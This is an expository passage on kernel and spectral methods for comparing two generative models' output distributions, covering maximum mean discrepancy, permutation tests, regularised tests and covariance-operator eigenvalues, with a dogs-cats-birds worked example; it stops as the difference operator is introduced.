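# Spectral and kernel methods for comparing the output distributions of two generative models, with and without prompts

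## Samples, kernels and covariance operators

A generative model is a program that, after training on examples, produces new images, texts, sounds or other data. Most current models do so in response to a prompt, a written request such as "a dog on a beach". The same prompt can produce different outputs on different runs, so a model defines a probability distribution over outputs, and comparing two models means comparing their distributions. Kernel methods do this by turning a sample of each model's outputs into an average vector or a matrix in a space of features. Spectral methods then take the eigenvectors of the difference between two such matrices, which indicate the kinds of output that one model produces more often than the other. The investigator looks for kinds of output that the test model produces more often than the reference model.

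### Why the comparison starts from samples

Many generative models do not supply the probability of a given output, so one often cannot compare two models directly from these probabilities. A generative adversarial network (GAN), for example, maps random noise to an image. One can draw samples from its distribution but usually cannot evaluate the density at a point (*The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations*, 2026). Diffusion models, which form an image by removing noise step by step, have a likelihood that is "even less tractable" than that of continuous normalizing flows, a related family (*Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling*, 2026).

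Language models compute a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), but outsiders rarely see these probabilities. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 500 models, return log probabilities on request, and then only for the 5 to 20 most probable tokens. Two models may also split the same string into different tokens, in which case their token probabilities are not directly comparable (*Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, 2026). Converting to bits per byte of text helps, but Magnusson and colleagues, cited in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026), hold that this only partly corrects for different vocabularies. Even exact string probabilities would not show when two models give the same answer in different words.

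By contrast, anyone who can use the model can sample from it. *DiFR* (2025) notes that a kernel test by Gao and colleagues works on black-box services because it needs only completions from both sides of the comparison.

### Whether, how far and where

An investigator with samples from two models can use a hypothesis test with a controlled rate of false alarms to decide whether the models differ, compute a distance to measure how far apart they are, or list the outputs or prompts on which they differ.

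Statisticians had methods for finding where two distributions differ well before the current generative models. Kim, Lee and Lei (2018), in *Global and Local Two-Sample Tests via Regression*, compared the shapes of galaxies with high and low rates of star formation. A global test could only accept or reject the hypothesis that the two populations were alike, not explain how they differed. They therefore added local tests at individual points of a seven-dimensional space of shape statistics and marked the regions where one population was significantly denser than the other. Jitkrittum, Szabó and colleagues (2016), in *Interpretable Distribution Features with Maximum Testing Power*, used kernels to choose the locations at which two distributions are easiest to tell apart. These locations show where the distributions differ.

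Two generative models may differ in how they respond to a particular prompt. *PromptSplit* (Lotfian, Jalali and Farnia, 2026) gives the example of two image models, one of which draws a woman whenever the prompt contains the word "person" while the other always draws a man. This difference need not make either model's pictures worse, so a measure of image quality may not detect it.

The Fréchet inception distance (FID), a standard score for image models, fits a Gaussian to each of two sets of image features. As Lee and Kim (2026) set out in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, it then reduces the two means and covariances to the single number ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½). This number adds up the discrepancies over all directions of the feature space, so it does not show which directions contribute to the total. It is also positive even for two samples from the same model,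 so a positive value alone does not show that the models differ.

### From an output to a kernel value

Raw outputs are a poor basis for comparison, since two photographs of the same dog can differ in nearly every pixel. The usual first step is to apply an embedding model, a trained network that turns each image or text into a vector and ideally places similar items near each other. Common choices include Inception, CLIP and DINOv2 for images and Sentence-BERT for text. *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models* (Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov, 2026) uses DINOv2. In the experiments in *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation* (Radzikowski and Modrzejewski, 2026), Inception gives 2,048 numbers per image and CLaMP 2, an embedding model for music, gives 768 per piece. Below, x stands for an output or its embedding vector, depending on context.

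A kernel is a function k(x, y) that scores the similarity of two items and equals an inner product of their feature vectors:

k(x, y) = ⟨φ(x), φ(y)⟩.

The feature map φ sends an item to its feature vector. It acts on the output of the embedding model, and its feature space is generally different from the embedding space. *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (Muandet, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2016) gives a small example that can be written out in full. For x = (x₁, x₂), let φ(x) = (x₁², x₂², √2·x₁x₂). Then ⟨φ(x), φ(y)⟩ equals the square of the inner product ⟨x, y⟩. For x = (1, 2) and y = (3, 1), squaring the inner product gives (1·3 + 2·1)² = 25. The feature vectors are (1, 4, 2√2) and (9, 1, 3√2), and their inner product is also 9 + 4 + 12 = 25.

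Evaluating k(x, y) directly gives the inner product of the feature vectors φ(x) and φ(y) without computing the vectors themselves. This is called the "kernel trick", and it is useful because feature maps can have a very large or infinite number of coordinates. It requires k to be symmetric and positive semidefinite. Positive semidefinite means that for any items x₁, …, xₙ and any real numbers c₁, …, cₙ, the sum of cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all i and j is at least zero. Every inner product of features satisfies this condition, because the sum is then the squared length of c₁φ(x₁) + … + cₙφ(xₙ). Conversely, every symmetric function that satisfies the condition has a feature map.

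Much of the work on generative models uses the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / (2σ²)),

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between the two embedding vectors and the bandwidth σ sets the scale on which two outputs count as alike. Two identical vectors score 1. At a distance of σ the score is 0.61, at 2σ it is 0.14 and at 3σ it is 0.01. The feature map of this kernel has infinitely many dimensions. Farnia and colleagues set σ = 35 for DINOv2 vectors, while a common default in audio, which Radzikowski and Modrzejewski test, takes the median distance between pairs of samples; what a comparison can detect depends on this choice and on the embedding model. A reader who moves between papers should check the formula as well as the number, because some authors leave out the factor 2, and their σ is then √2 times the one here.

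The Gaussian kernel satisfies k(x, x) = 1 for every x, so all feature vectors have length 1. *The Maximum von Neumann Entropy Principle* (2026) describes how to give other kernels this property by dividing k(x, y) by √(k(x, x)·k(y, y)). In the small example above, k(x, x) = 25 and k(y, y) = 100, so the normalised similarity of the two points is 25/50 = 0.5.

For a sample of n outputs, the kernel matrix K (also called the Gram matrix) is the n × n table with k(xᵢ, xⱼ) in row i and column j. If the kernel is normalised, every diagonal entry is 1.

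### The kernel covariance operator

The simplest summary of a distribution P in feature space is its average feature vector μ_P = E[φ(X)], the kernel mean embedding, and the distance between two such vectors is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Spectral comparison needs a second summary, the kernel covariance operator:

C_P = E[φ(X)φ(X)ᵀ], which one estimates from n samples by Ĉ = (1/n) Σᵢ φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ.

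When the features have d coordinates, φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ is a d × d matrix, and C_P is the average of these matrices. The word "operator" covers the case of infinitely many coordinates, where φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ is the rule that sends a vector v to ⟨φ(x), v⟩φ(x). For a direction v of unit length,

⟨v, C_P v⟩ = E[⟨φ(X), v⟩²],

which is the average squared length of the outputs' projections onto v. An eigenvector with a large eigenvalue is therefore a direction along which much of the model's output lies.

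Despite its name, the covariance operator C_P used here keeps the mean, which an ordinary covariance matrix subtracts. Bach (2022), in *Information Theory with Kernel Methods*, also keeps the mean and notes that covariance operators usually subtract μ_P μ_Pᵀ. He shows that C_P is an average feature vector for the squared kernel k(x, y)², and that with a Gaussian kernel on a bounded, closed set of vectors, two different distributions always have different operators. This guarantee applies to distributions of embedding vectors, so C_P cannot detect a difference that the embedding model has already removed.

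Nobody can write down Ĉ for a Gaussian kernel, because it has infinitely many rows, but its nonzero eigenvalues are those of the n × n table K/n. To see why, let Φ be the matrix whose i-th row is φ(xᵢ)ᵀ. Row i of Φ times row j is k(xᵢ, xⱼ), so

K/n = ΦΦᵀ/n and Ĉ = ΦᵀΦ/n.

Suppose u is an eigenvector of K/n with eigenvalue λ ≠ 0, that is, ΦΦᵀu/n = λu. Multiply both sides on the left by Φᵀ:

(ΦᵀΦ/n)(Φᵀu) = λ(Φᵀu).

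So Φᵀu is an eigenvector of Ĉ with the same eigenvalue, provided that it is not zero. It cannot be zero because ΦΦᵀu/n equals λu, which is nonzero. The same argument with Φ in place of Φᵀ leads from Ĉ back to K/n. Both maps keep independent eigenvectors with the same eigenvalue independent, so the multiplicities agree too. The same steps work with infinitely many features. Farnia and colleagues state the identity in this form; Lotfian and colleagues print the two products the other way round, a slip of notation that does not affect the result.

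The proof also yields eigenvectors of the form Φᵀu = u₁φ(x₁) + … + uₙφ(xₙ), which are weighted sums of the samples' feature vectors. The samples with the largest weights show what each eigenvector represents.

The eigenvalues of K/n add up to its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries. When k(x, x) = 1, each of the n diagonal entries is 1/n, so the eigenvalues sum to 1. They are also nonnegative because K is positive semidefinite, so they can be treated as proportions. The same holds for the exact operator C_P, whose trace is E[k(X, X)] = 1.

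### Three kinds of output

Suppose two image models produce only dogs, cats and birds. The test model produces 50% dogs, 30% cats and 20% birds, while the reference model produces 50% dogs, 20% cats and 30% birds. Suppose also that the kernel is 1 for two images of the same kind and 0 for two images of different kinds. Images of different kinds then have orthogonal feature vectors, such as (1, 0, 0) for every dog, (0, 1, 0) for every cat and (0, 0, 1) for every bird.

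With P for the test model and Q for the reference model, the mean vectors are the lists of frequencies:

μ_P = 0.5·(1, 0, 0) + 0.3·(0, 1, 0) + 0.2·(0, 0, 1) = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2)

μ_Q = (0.5, 0.2, 0.3)

For the covariance matrices, φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ for a dog is a 3 × 3 matrix with a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. Cats and birds put their 1 in the second and third places on the diagonal. Weighted by the frequencies, these matrices add up to:

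```
        0.5   0    0               0.5   0    0
C_P =    0   0.3   0       C_Q =    0   0.2   0
         0    0   0.2               0    0   0.3
```

The eigenvalues are the frequencies of the three kinds, which sum to 1, and each eigenvector corresponds to one kind. Bach gives the general version for any finite set of items with orthonormal features, and notes that the covariance operators of all distributions on such a set share the same eigenvectors.

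The kernel matrix leads to the same numbers. If ten images from the test model are five dogs, three cats and two birds, in that order, K has 5 × 5, 3 × 3 and 2 × 2 blocks of ones along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. An m × m block of ones has a single nonzero eigenvalue, m, so the eigenvalues of K/10 are 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and seven zeros. The eigenvector for 0.5 has equal weights on the five dogs and zero weight on the other images. A real sample of ten would often have different proportions. According to Muandet and colleagues, the error in the estimated operator shrinks like 1/√n, so four times as many samples halve it.

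In this example, centring C_P by subtracting μ_P μ_Pᵀ gives a matrix with 0.25, 0.21 and 0.16 on the diagonal and negative entries elsewhere. Each row sums to zero, so one eigenvalue is zero, and the other two no longer match the frequency of any kind.

With real embeddings, two pictures of dogs score below 1 and a dog and a cat score above 0, so the eigenvalues only approximate the frequencies. The approximation is good only when the kinds form tight, well-separated clusters.

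### With and without prompts

Let P(x | t) be the distribution of the test model's outputs for a prompt t, and Q(x | t) that of the reference model. A prompt-free comparison pools each model's outputs over all prompts, ignores which prompt produced each output, and compares the two pooled distributions. Lotfian and colleagues describe this as marginalizing over prompts. A prompt-conditioned comparison compares P(x | t) with Q(x | t) for the same prompt t. Chauvin and colleagues use the conditioned sense when they count two services as equivalent only if their responses have the same distribution for every prompt. In the example of the dogs, cats and birds, a prompt-free comparison uses one set of three frequencies per model, while a prompt-conditioned comparison uses one set per model for each prompt.

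## Comparing average feature vectors: the maximum mean discrepancy

The simplest kernel comparison of two models averages the feature vectors of each model's outputs and measures the distance between the two averages. This distance, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), measures how far apart the models are. It is also the basis for a test of whether they differ at all and a function that indicates which outputs account for the difference. The basic MMD compares outputs without using the prompts.

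### From average features to average similarities

In symbols, with μ_P and μ_Q for the kernel mean embeddings of the test and reference models,

MMD(P, Q) = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖.

The squared distance needs only kernel values. Multiplying it out gives

MMD² = ⟨μ_P, μ_P⟩ + ⟨μ_Q, μ_Q⟩ − 2⟨μ_P, μ_Q⟩
= E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)],

where X and X′ are independent outputs of the test model, and Y and Y′ of the reference model. The second line holds because the inner product of two averages is the average of the inner products. Squared MMD is therefore the average similarity within the test model, plus the average similarity within the reference model, minus twice the average similarity across the two.

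In the example of dogs, cats and birds, the mean embeddings were (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). Their difference is (0, 0.1, −0.1), so squared MMD is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. The three averages give the same result. Two random outputs of the test model are of the same kind with probability 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, and the same holds for the reference model. Two random outputs, one from each model, are of the same kind with probability 0.25 + 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.37. Squared MMD is therefore 0.38 + 0.38 − 2·0.37 = 0.02.

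With n outputs x₁, …, xₙ from the test model and m outputs y₁, …, yₘ from the reference model, sample averages replace the expectations. Mukherjee and Sriperumbudur (2025), in *Minimax Optimal Kernel Two-Sample Tests with Random Features*, give the usual estimator:

(1/(n(n−1))) Σ_{i≠j} k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/(m(m−1))) Σ_{i≠j} k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − (2/(nm)) Σ_{i,j} k(xᵢ, yⱼ).

The first two sums leave out the similarity of each output to itself, which is always 1 for a normalised kernel and would inflate the estimate. This makes the estimator unbiased, so its average over many repeated samples is the true squared MMD, though a single estimate can be negative.

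### Characteristic kernels

With some kernels, two different distributions can have the same mean embedding, which makes their MMD zero. The feature map φ(x) = (x₁², x₂², √2·x₁x₂) from the earlier example sends x and −x to the same vector. The MMD between a model that always outputs (1, 2) and one that always outputs (−1, −2) is therefore zero.

A kernel is characteristic if different distributions always have different mean embeddings. With such a kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are equal. *Measuring Differences between Conditional Distributions using Kernel Embeddings* (Moskvichev, Chau and Sejdinovic, 2026) gives the Gaussian and Matérn kernels as common examples of characteristic kernels.

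An average feature vector can determine a whole distribution. The inner product ⟨μ_P, φ(x)⟩ equals E[k(x, X)], the average similarity of the point x to the model's outputs, so the mean embedding μ_P fixes this average at every x. For a Gaussian kernel, these averages form a blurred version of the model's distribution, and Gaussian blurring never makes two different distributions identical. It can make them very similar, however, so a realistic number of samples may not reveal the difference even when the kernel is characteristic.

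### The witness function

Hagrass, Sriperumbudur and Li (2022), in *Spectral Regularized Kernel Two-Sample Tests*, give an equivalent definition of MMD, which explains the word "maximum". Consider all functions of the form f(x) = ⟨w, φ(x)⟩ with ‖w‖ ≤ 1. MMD is the largest difference E[f(X)] − E[f(Y)] that any of them achieves. This difference equals ⟨w, μ_P − μ_Q⟩, so it is largest when w points in the direction of μ_P − μ_Q. Up to a scale factor, the best function is

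f*(x) = E[k(x, X)] − E[k(x, Y)].

Statisticians call this the witness function. It is positive at x if outputs near x, on the scale that the kernel sets, are more common in the test model than in the reference model, and negative if they are less common. In the example it is 0 for a dog, 0.1 for a cat and −0.1 for a bird. Its average is 0.01 over the test model's outputs and −0.01 over the reference model's, and the difference is again the squared MMD of 0.02.

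The estimate of f* at a given image is the image's average similarity to the test sample minus its average similarity to the reference sample. Sorting images by this value puts the test model's most over-represented outputs at the top. But each image gets only one number, so if the test model produces too many cats and too many foxes, both appear near the top and the ranking doesn't separate them. The eigenvectors of a difference of covariance operators can separate the two groups.

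### Scores for image models

The best-known use of MMD on generative models is scoring image quality. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues, 2018) proposed the kernel inception distance (KID) as an alternative to the Fréchet inception distance. KID is the squared MMD between generated and real images, computed on Inception vectors of length d = 2,048 with the kernel (⟨x, y⟩/d + 1)³. Its estimator is unbiased, so it averages to zero for two samples from the same source, while the Fréchet distance between them stays positive.

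The cubic kernel is not characteristic. Its features are products of at most three coordinates, so KID is zero for any two distributions with the same averages of these products. *Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana et al., 2024) uses a Gaussian kernel instead and replaces Inception with CLIP, an embedding model trained on images and their captions. It argues that the Fréchet distance relies on the poor assumption that the features are Gaussian, and that the distance can disagree with human raters.

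They called their score CMMD, for CLIP maximum mean discrepancy. As Moskvichev and colleagues note, Ren and colleagues had already used that abbreviation in 2016 for a distance between conditional distributions. The CLIP-based score compares two pools of images without using the prompts or conditioning on anything else.

Computing either score for each model against the same real images does not compare the two models directly. Suppose a collection of real photographs contains 50% dogs, 25% cats and 25% birds. The test model's squared MMD from this collection is 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005, and the reference model's is also 0.005. The scores are equal even though one model produces 1.5 times as many cats as the other. Finding this difference requires computing the MMD between the two models' outputs.

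### Two samples from one model

An estimated distance needs a standard of comparison, because two samples from the same model almost never have the same average. Suppose the test model produces five dogs, three cats and two birds in one run of ten, and six dogs, two cats and two birds in the next. The average feature vectors are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), and their squared distance is 0.02. This equals the true squared MMD between the two models, even though both samples came from the test model.

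For these two samples, the unbiased estimator gives 28/90 + 34/90 − 2·(40/100) = −0.11. When both samples come from the same model, the estimator averages to zero over many pairs of samples, but a single estimate can be far from zero.

The squared distance between the sample averages, by contrast, has a positive expected value even when both samples come from the same model. For a normalised kernel and samples of sizes n and m, this expected value is (1/n + 1/m)(1 − ‖μ_P‖²). With ten images in each sample, it is 0.2·(1 − 0.38) = 0.124, six times the true squared MMD between the two models. With 1,000 images in each, it is 0.00124.

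### The permutation test

A test compares the observed value with the values that would arise if the models were the same. Their distribution is the null distribution. For large samples and suitable scaling, Hagrass and colleagues describe it as an infinite weighted sum of chi-squared variables with no simple formula. The permutation test avoids the formula by producing the null distribution from the samples themselves:

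1. Compute the estimate of squared MMD between the n test outputs and the m reference outputs.
2. Pool all n + m outputs and discard the labels that show which model produced each one.
3. Pick n outputs at random, treat them as the test sample and the rest as the reference sample, and compute the estimate again.
4. Repeat the third step B times, for example 999 times.
5. Count the recomputed values that are at least as large as the original. Add 1 to this count and divide by B + 1 to obtain the p-value.
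6. Conclude that the models differ if the p-value is at most α, usually 0.05.

If the models are the same and all outputs are independent, every assignment of labels is equally likely, so the original value is no more likely than any shuffled value to be among the largest. The probability of a false alarm is therefore at most α, called the level of the test, for samples of any size. Every permutation uses the same outputs, so the kernel matrix has to be computed only once.

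With very small samples, the test may be unable to reject even when the two models' outputs are completely different. Suppose the test model produces three cats and the reference model three birds. There are 20 ways to split six images into two groups of three, and two of them separate the cats from the birds, namely the original split and the same split with the groups swapped. The p-value over all 20 splits is 2/20 = 0.1, so the test cannot reject at the 5% level. With four cats and four birds, the p-value is 2/70 ≈ 0.03.

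The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference that exists. It depends on the size of the difference and the number of samples. For the two models of dogs, cats and birds, a large-sample approximation gives the MMD test at the 5% level a power of 80% with slightly under 300 outputs from each model.

The choice of B matters most when a test combines many settings. Hagrass and colleagues ran a test that combined roughly 300 settings and rejected if any one of them did, at an intended overall level of 5%. On one-dimensional Gaussian data, it gave false alarms in 9.4% of runs with 100 permutations, 6.8% with 150 and 3.8% with 250. Each setting is tested at about 1/300 of the 5% level, and a few hundred permutations are too few to estimate so small a probability accurately. They left the original value out of the count in step 5. Including it guarantees a false alarm rate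 of at most 5% for every B, but in their experience the test then needs far more permutations to reach the same power.

The two samples need not be the same size. For a fixed total of 2,000, Hagrass and colleagues found the highest power with 1,000 from each distribution. But when more outputs are available from one distribution, using them helps. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) compares CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs, with CIFAR-10.1, a later set of 2,031, and reports higher power when the test uses the additional CIFAR-10 images. This imbalance is common with generative models, where one model may be free to run and the other available only through a paid service.

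Permutations also take time. *Incomplete U-Statistics of Equireplicate Designs* (2025) presents a version of the test that averages over a selected subset of pairs and sets its threshold from a variance estimate instead of permutations. On CIFAR-10 images, it ran about 1,000 times faster than a permutation test using the same statistic, with no evidence of lower power.

With a characteristic kernel and enough samples, the test will reject equality for any two models whose embedded outputs differ in distribution, however slightly. An investigator may therefore prefer to test whether the models are close enough. *Are Two Datasets Close Enough With Statistical Significance?* (2025) presents a test for this that scales MMD by the norms of the two mean embeddings. When used to test equality, the scaled version had higher average power than ordinary MMD with each of four types of kernel.

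For text, the same procedure works with any kernel on strings or their embedding vectors. The test by Gao and colleagues for black-box language models is of this type but also accounts for the prompts.

### Why some differences carry little weight

MMD does not give all differences between two models the same weight. To see this, mix the outputs of the two models in equal parts and take the covariance operator of the mixture, this time with the mean subtracted. Its eigenvectors are directions in feature space, and each eigenvalue λᵢ is the variance of the mixed outputs along one direction. Let dᵢ be the difference between the two models' means along that direction, in units of the standard deviation √λᵢ. Then

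MMD² = λ₁d₁² + λ₂d₂² + λ₃d₃² + …

Hagrass and colleagues derive an equivalent form of this sum. The eigenvalues have a finite total, so they must shrink towards zero. A difference along a low-variance direction therefore adds little to MMD, even when it is large in standard deviations.

In the example with dogs, cats and birds, the whole difference lies along the direction that contrasts cats with birds. The variance along that direction is 0.25 and d² is 0.08, so squared MMD is 0.25·0.08 = 0.02.

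The weight falls when the outputs are similar under the kernel. Suppose two models draw only cats. The test model draws 60% tabby and 40% ginger, and the reference model draws 40% tabby and 60% ginger. If a tabby and a ginger cat had a kernel value of 0, squared MMD would be 0.08. With a more realistic value of 0.95, it is 0.004. The difference in frequencies is the same in both cases, and d² is 0.16 in both, but the variance along the direction from ginger to tabby drops from 0.5 to 0.025.

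If the models drew only cats, this would not affect the test, because chance variation would shrink by the same factor of 20. But when both models also draw dogs and birds, the number of each varies from sample to sample. This variation falls along high-variance directions and can hide the small contribution from the colour of the cats.

### Tests that reweight the directions

A remedy is to divide each term by its variance, with a small positive constant γ to keep the division stable. The weight of dᵢ² then changes from λᵢ to λᵢ/(λᵢ + γ). With γ = 0.01, a direction with variance 0.5 has weight 0.98 and one with variance 0.025 has weight 0.71. Under MMD the first would have counted 20 times as much as the second. Directions with variance far below γ still count for almost nothing. In operator form, with Σ for the centred covariance operator and I for the identity, the new quantity is

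‖(Σ + γI)^(−1/2) (μ_P − μ_Q)‖².

*Testing for Homogeneity with Kernel Fisher Discriminant Analysis* (Harchaoui, Bach and Moulines, 2008) builds a test on this idea, with Σ pooled from the covariances within each sample. Fisher discriminant analysis finds the direction in which two groups are furthest apart relative to the spread within them. If the kernel is the ordinary inner product and γ = 0, the statistic is Hotelling's T², the standard statistic for testing whether two mean vectors differ. If the kernel's feature space is infinite-dimensional, γ cannot be zero, because a covariance operator estimated from finitely many samples has no inverse.

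One comparison of MMD with the Fisher test used a uniform distribution and a version of it with one added wave. The kernel's eigenvalues fell with the fourth power of the wave's frequency. In a large-sample calculation, both tests had high power when the wave was the first component. For the fifth and ninth components, MMD's power dropped sharply, while the Fisher test kept some power as long as γ was no larger than that component's eigenvalue. When γ was much larger, the Fisher test's power fell to the level α, no better than rejecting at random.

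The advantage is less clear on their real data, which were recordings of eight female speakers with 3,000 samples per speaker. They tested whether two sets of samples came from the same person. The Fisher test reached 90% power at a low significance level, but MMD also performed well. They set the threshold by resampling whole blocks instead of single observations, because samples from one recording are not independent. The same caution applies to generated outputs that depend on each other, such as successive replies in one conversation.

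Hagrass and colleagues generalised the method to a family of spectral regularised tests, which reweight the eigenvalues, and calculated how much less sensitive plain MMD is. They measured the difference between distributions with a squared distance that compares frequencies directly, without using the kernel. When the eigenvalues fall with the square of their rank and the ratio of the distributions is moderately smooth (θ = ½ in their notation), the smallest difference that plain MMD can detect in the worst case shrinks like N^(−1/2), where N is the total sample size. The best possible rate is N^(−4/5), which the regularised test achieves. Detecting a squared distance one tenth as large therefore takes 100 times as many samples with plain MMD, but about 18 times as many with the regularised test.

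Their experiments used simulated data and small images, with 500 repetitions at the 5% level. One experiment resembles testing a generative model that has stopped producing some kinds of output. They drew two samples of 500 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. One sample came from all ten digits and the other from a set with some digits missing; in the hardest case, only the 8 was missing. The regularised test had higher power than an MMD test that combined several bandwidths, and the gap was largest in the hard cases.

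The regularised test was not always the most powerful. When two Gaussian distributions differed only in their means, the energy test, an older method based on distances between points, had the highest power, with the regularised test close behind. For a shift between heavy-tailed Cauchy distributions in 1 or 10 dimensions, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares cumulative distributions, was usually best.

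### What reweighting costs

Plain MMD needs the kernel values for all pairs of outputs, so its running time grows with the square of the sample size. The regularised test also needs eigenvalues, so its running time can grow with the cube of the sample size. With 10,000 outputs from each model, plain MMD takes 4 × 10⁸ basic steps and the regularised test can take 8 × 10¹², before any permutations. Hagrass and colleagues reduce the computation by setting aside part of each sample to estimate the covariance operator. They suggest setting aside a twentieth of the combined sample size from each sample, which would be 50 outputs from each sample of 500, but the test can no longer use these outputs to estimate the means.

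Mukherjee and Sriperumbudur instead approximate the kernel with a limited set of random features, which speeds up the regularised test but slightly reduces its power. For plain MMD, *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (2024) finds that power rises towards that of the full test as the number of features grows. With a fixed number of features, power declines quickly as the data's dimension increases.

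The test also depends on γ. Too large a value makes it miss the fine differences it was meant to find, while too small a value lets in noise from poorly estimated directions at nearly full weight. Hagrass and colleagues therefore try a grid of values, which produces the hundreds of settings and increases the number of permutations needed.

A smaller kernel bandwidth can serve the same purpose as reweighting. In *Regularization vs. Convolution in Kernel-Based Hypothesis Testing*, Hagrass and Sriperumbudur (2026) prove that both can meet the same condition, which ensures that fine differences between smooth densities keep enough weight. Plain MMD can reach the best possible rate for such densities if the bandwidth shrinks as the sample grows. With Laplace or Matérn kernels, reweighting can reach this rate at a fixed bandwidth. For the Gaussian kernel, their analysis requires a shrinking bandwidth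 even with reweighting, because the kernel's eigenvalues fall too fast.

These guarantees are weak for high-dimensional embeddings. The best rate is N^(−4s/(4s+d)), where N is the number of samples, s is the smoothness of the difference and d is the dimension. For s = 2 and a 768-dimensional embedding, the exponent is about −0.01, so in the worst case even a very large increase in samples barely helps. Real embedding vectors usually occupy a much smaller part of the space, so tests on them can do far better than this bound.

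Whether MMD's weighting is a defect depends on which differences matter. Hagrass and Sriperumbudur cite a 2026 proof by Kim and Schrab that the plain MMD test is already optimal if one measures the difference by MMD itself. An investigator has reason to reweight if they want to find any change in frequency, however similar the outputs, but not if they accept the kernel's rating of tabby and ginger cats as nearly the same.

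The reweighted tests compare mean embeddings and use the covariance operator only to set the weights. *Likelihood Ratio Tests by Kernel Gaussian Embedding* (Santoro and Panaretos, 2025) compares the covariance operators as well. It represents each distribution by a Gaussian in feature space, with that distribution's mean embedding and uncentred covariance operator, and measures how far apart the two Gaussians are. With exact operators and a suitable kernel, the relative entropy between the Gaussians is zero if the distributions are equal and infinite if they are not. When the operators are estimated from samples, the test needs regularisation and a permutation threshold, like the others. The paper reports large gains in power over existing tests on simulated and real data, especially when the data are high-dimensional or the difference is weak.

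## Subtracting covariance operators to find differing modes

The witness function can rank two unrelated kinds of output next to each other. Covariance operators can separate them, because each tight cluster of outputs contributes a large eigenvalue close to the cluster's frequency. Subtracting the reference model's operator from the test model's leaves positive eigenvalues for the clusters that are more frequent in the test model's outputs. *An Interpretable Evaluation of Entropy-based Novelty of Generative Models* (Zhang, Li and Farnia, 2024) builds a comparison method on this subtraction and proves bounds on how much the eigenvalues can differ from the frequencies.

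### Why eigenvalues approximate frequencies

A mode is a cluster of similar outputs. Suppose the test model's distribution is a mixture of k modes, where mode i has frequency ωᵢ and centre mᵢ, and the average squared distance of its outputs from the centre is at most σᵢ². Number the modes from most to least frequent, and let λ₁ ≥ … ≥ λₖ be the k largest eigenvalues of C_P under a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth σ. The proof by Zhang and colleagues gives

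Σᵢ (λᵢ − ωᵢ)² ≤ 4 Σᵢ ωᵢσᵢ²/σ² + 8 Σ_{i>j} ωᵢ exp(−‖mᵢ − mⱼ‖²/σ²).

The first error term grows with the spread of outputs within each mode, relative to the bandwidth. The second grows with the overlap between modes and falls very quickly as their centres move apart. An early version of the paper assumed sub-Gaussian modes, whose tails shrink at least as fast as a Gaussian's, and had a more complicated first error term. The later proof assumes only finite variance.

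The bound follows in two steps. First, move every output to the centre of its mode. Measure the size of an operator by its Hilbert–Schmidt norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For a normalised kernel,

‖φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ − φ(m)φ(m)ᵀ‖² = 2 − 2k(x, m)²,

and for the Gaussian kernel the right side is at most 2‖x − m‖²/σ². Averaged over all outputs, the move therefore changes C_P by at most 2 Σᵢ ωᵢσᵢ²/σ² in squared norm.

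After the move, the operator is the sum of ωᵢφ(mᵢ)φ(mᵢ)ᵀ over the k centres. Its nonzero eigenvalues are those of the k × k matrix with entries √(ωᵢωⱼ)·k(mᵢ, mⱼ). The diagonal entries are the frequencies, and the others are close to zero if the centres are far apart. By the Hoffman–Wielandt inequality, the sum of squared differences between the sorted eigenvalues of two symmetric matrices is at most the squared Frobenius norm of the difference between the matrices. Applying this to both steps gives the bound, with a somewhat smaller overlap term than the one above.

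The theorem explains why the method works when clusters are tight, but its guarantee is too weak to certify the eigenvalues of a real image model. Suppose the average squared distance from the centre of a mode is 0.01σ² and the centres are 4σ apart. The overlap term is then negligible and the spread term is 0.04, which allows a total eigenvalue error of 0.2, as large as the frequency of birds in the running example. Even this bound requires each coordinate of a 2,048-dimensional Inception vector to vary by only about 0.002σ within a mode.

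### The same spectrum for one model

Two diversity scores evaluate a single model, without a reference, using the eigenvalues λᵢ of K/n. As *Conditional Vendi Score* (2024) describes, Friedman and Dieng based the Vendi score on the von Neumann entropy −Σ λᵢ log λᵢ, while the Rényi kernel entropy (RKE) score uses log(1/Σ λᵢ²). The exponential of either entropy is an effective number of modes. For three modes with frequencies of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, this number is 2.80 for Vendi and 2.63 for RKE. RKE can be computed without finding the eigenvalues, because Σ λᵢ² is the sum of the squared entries of K/n, as *Towards a Scalable Reference-Free Evaluation of Generative Models* (2024) describes.

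Both entropies require eigenvalues that sum to 1, so *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) normalises its kernels. The entropies also depend on the kernel, and *The Representation Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2023) stresses that the entropy of a covariance operator does not estimate the Shannon or Rényi entropy of the data.

Scoring each model separately cannot show which modes differ. In the running example of dogs, cats and birds, the two models have the same three frequencies but assign them to different animals, so their scores are identical.

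### The difference operator

The difference operator is

Λ = C_P − ηC_Q,

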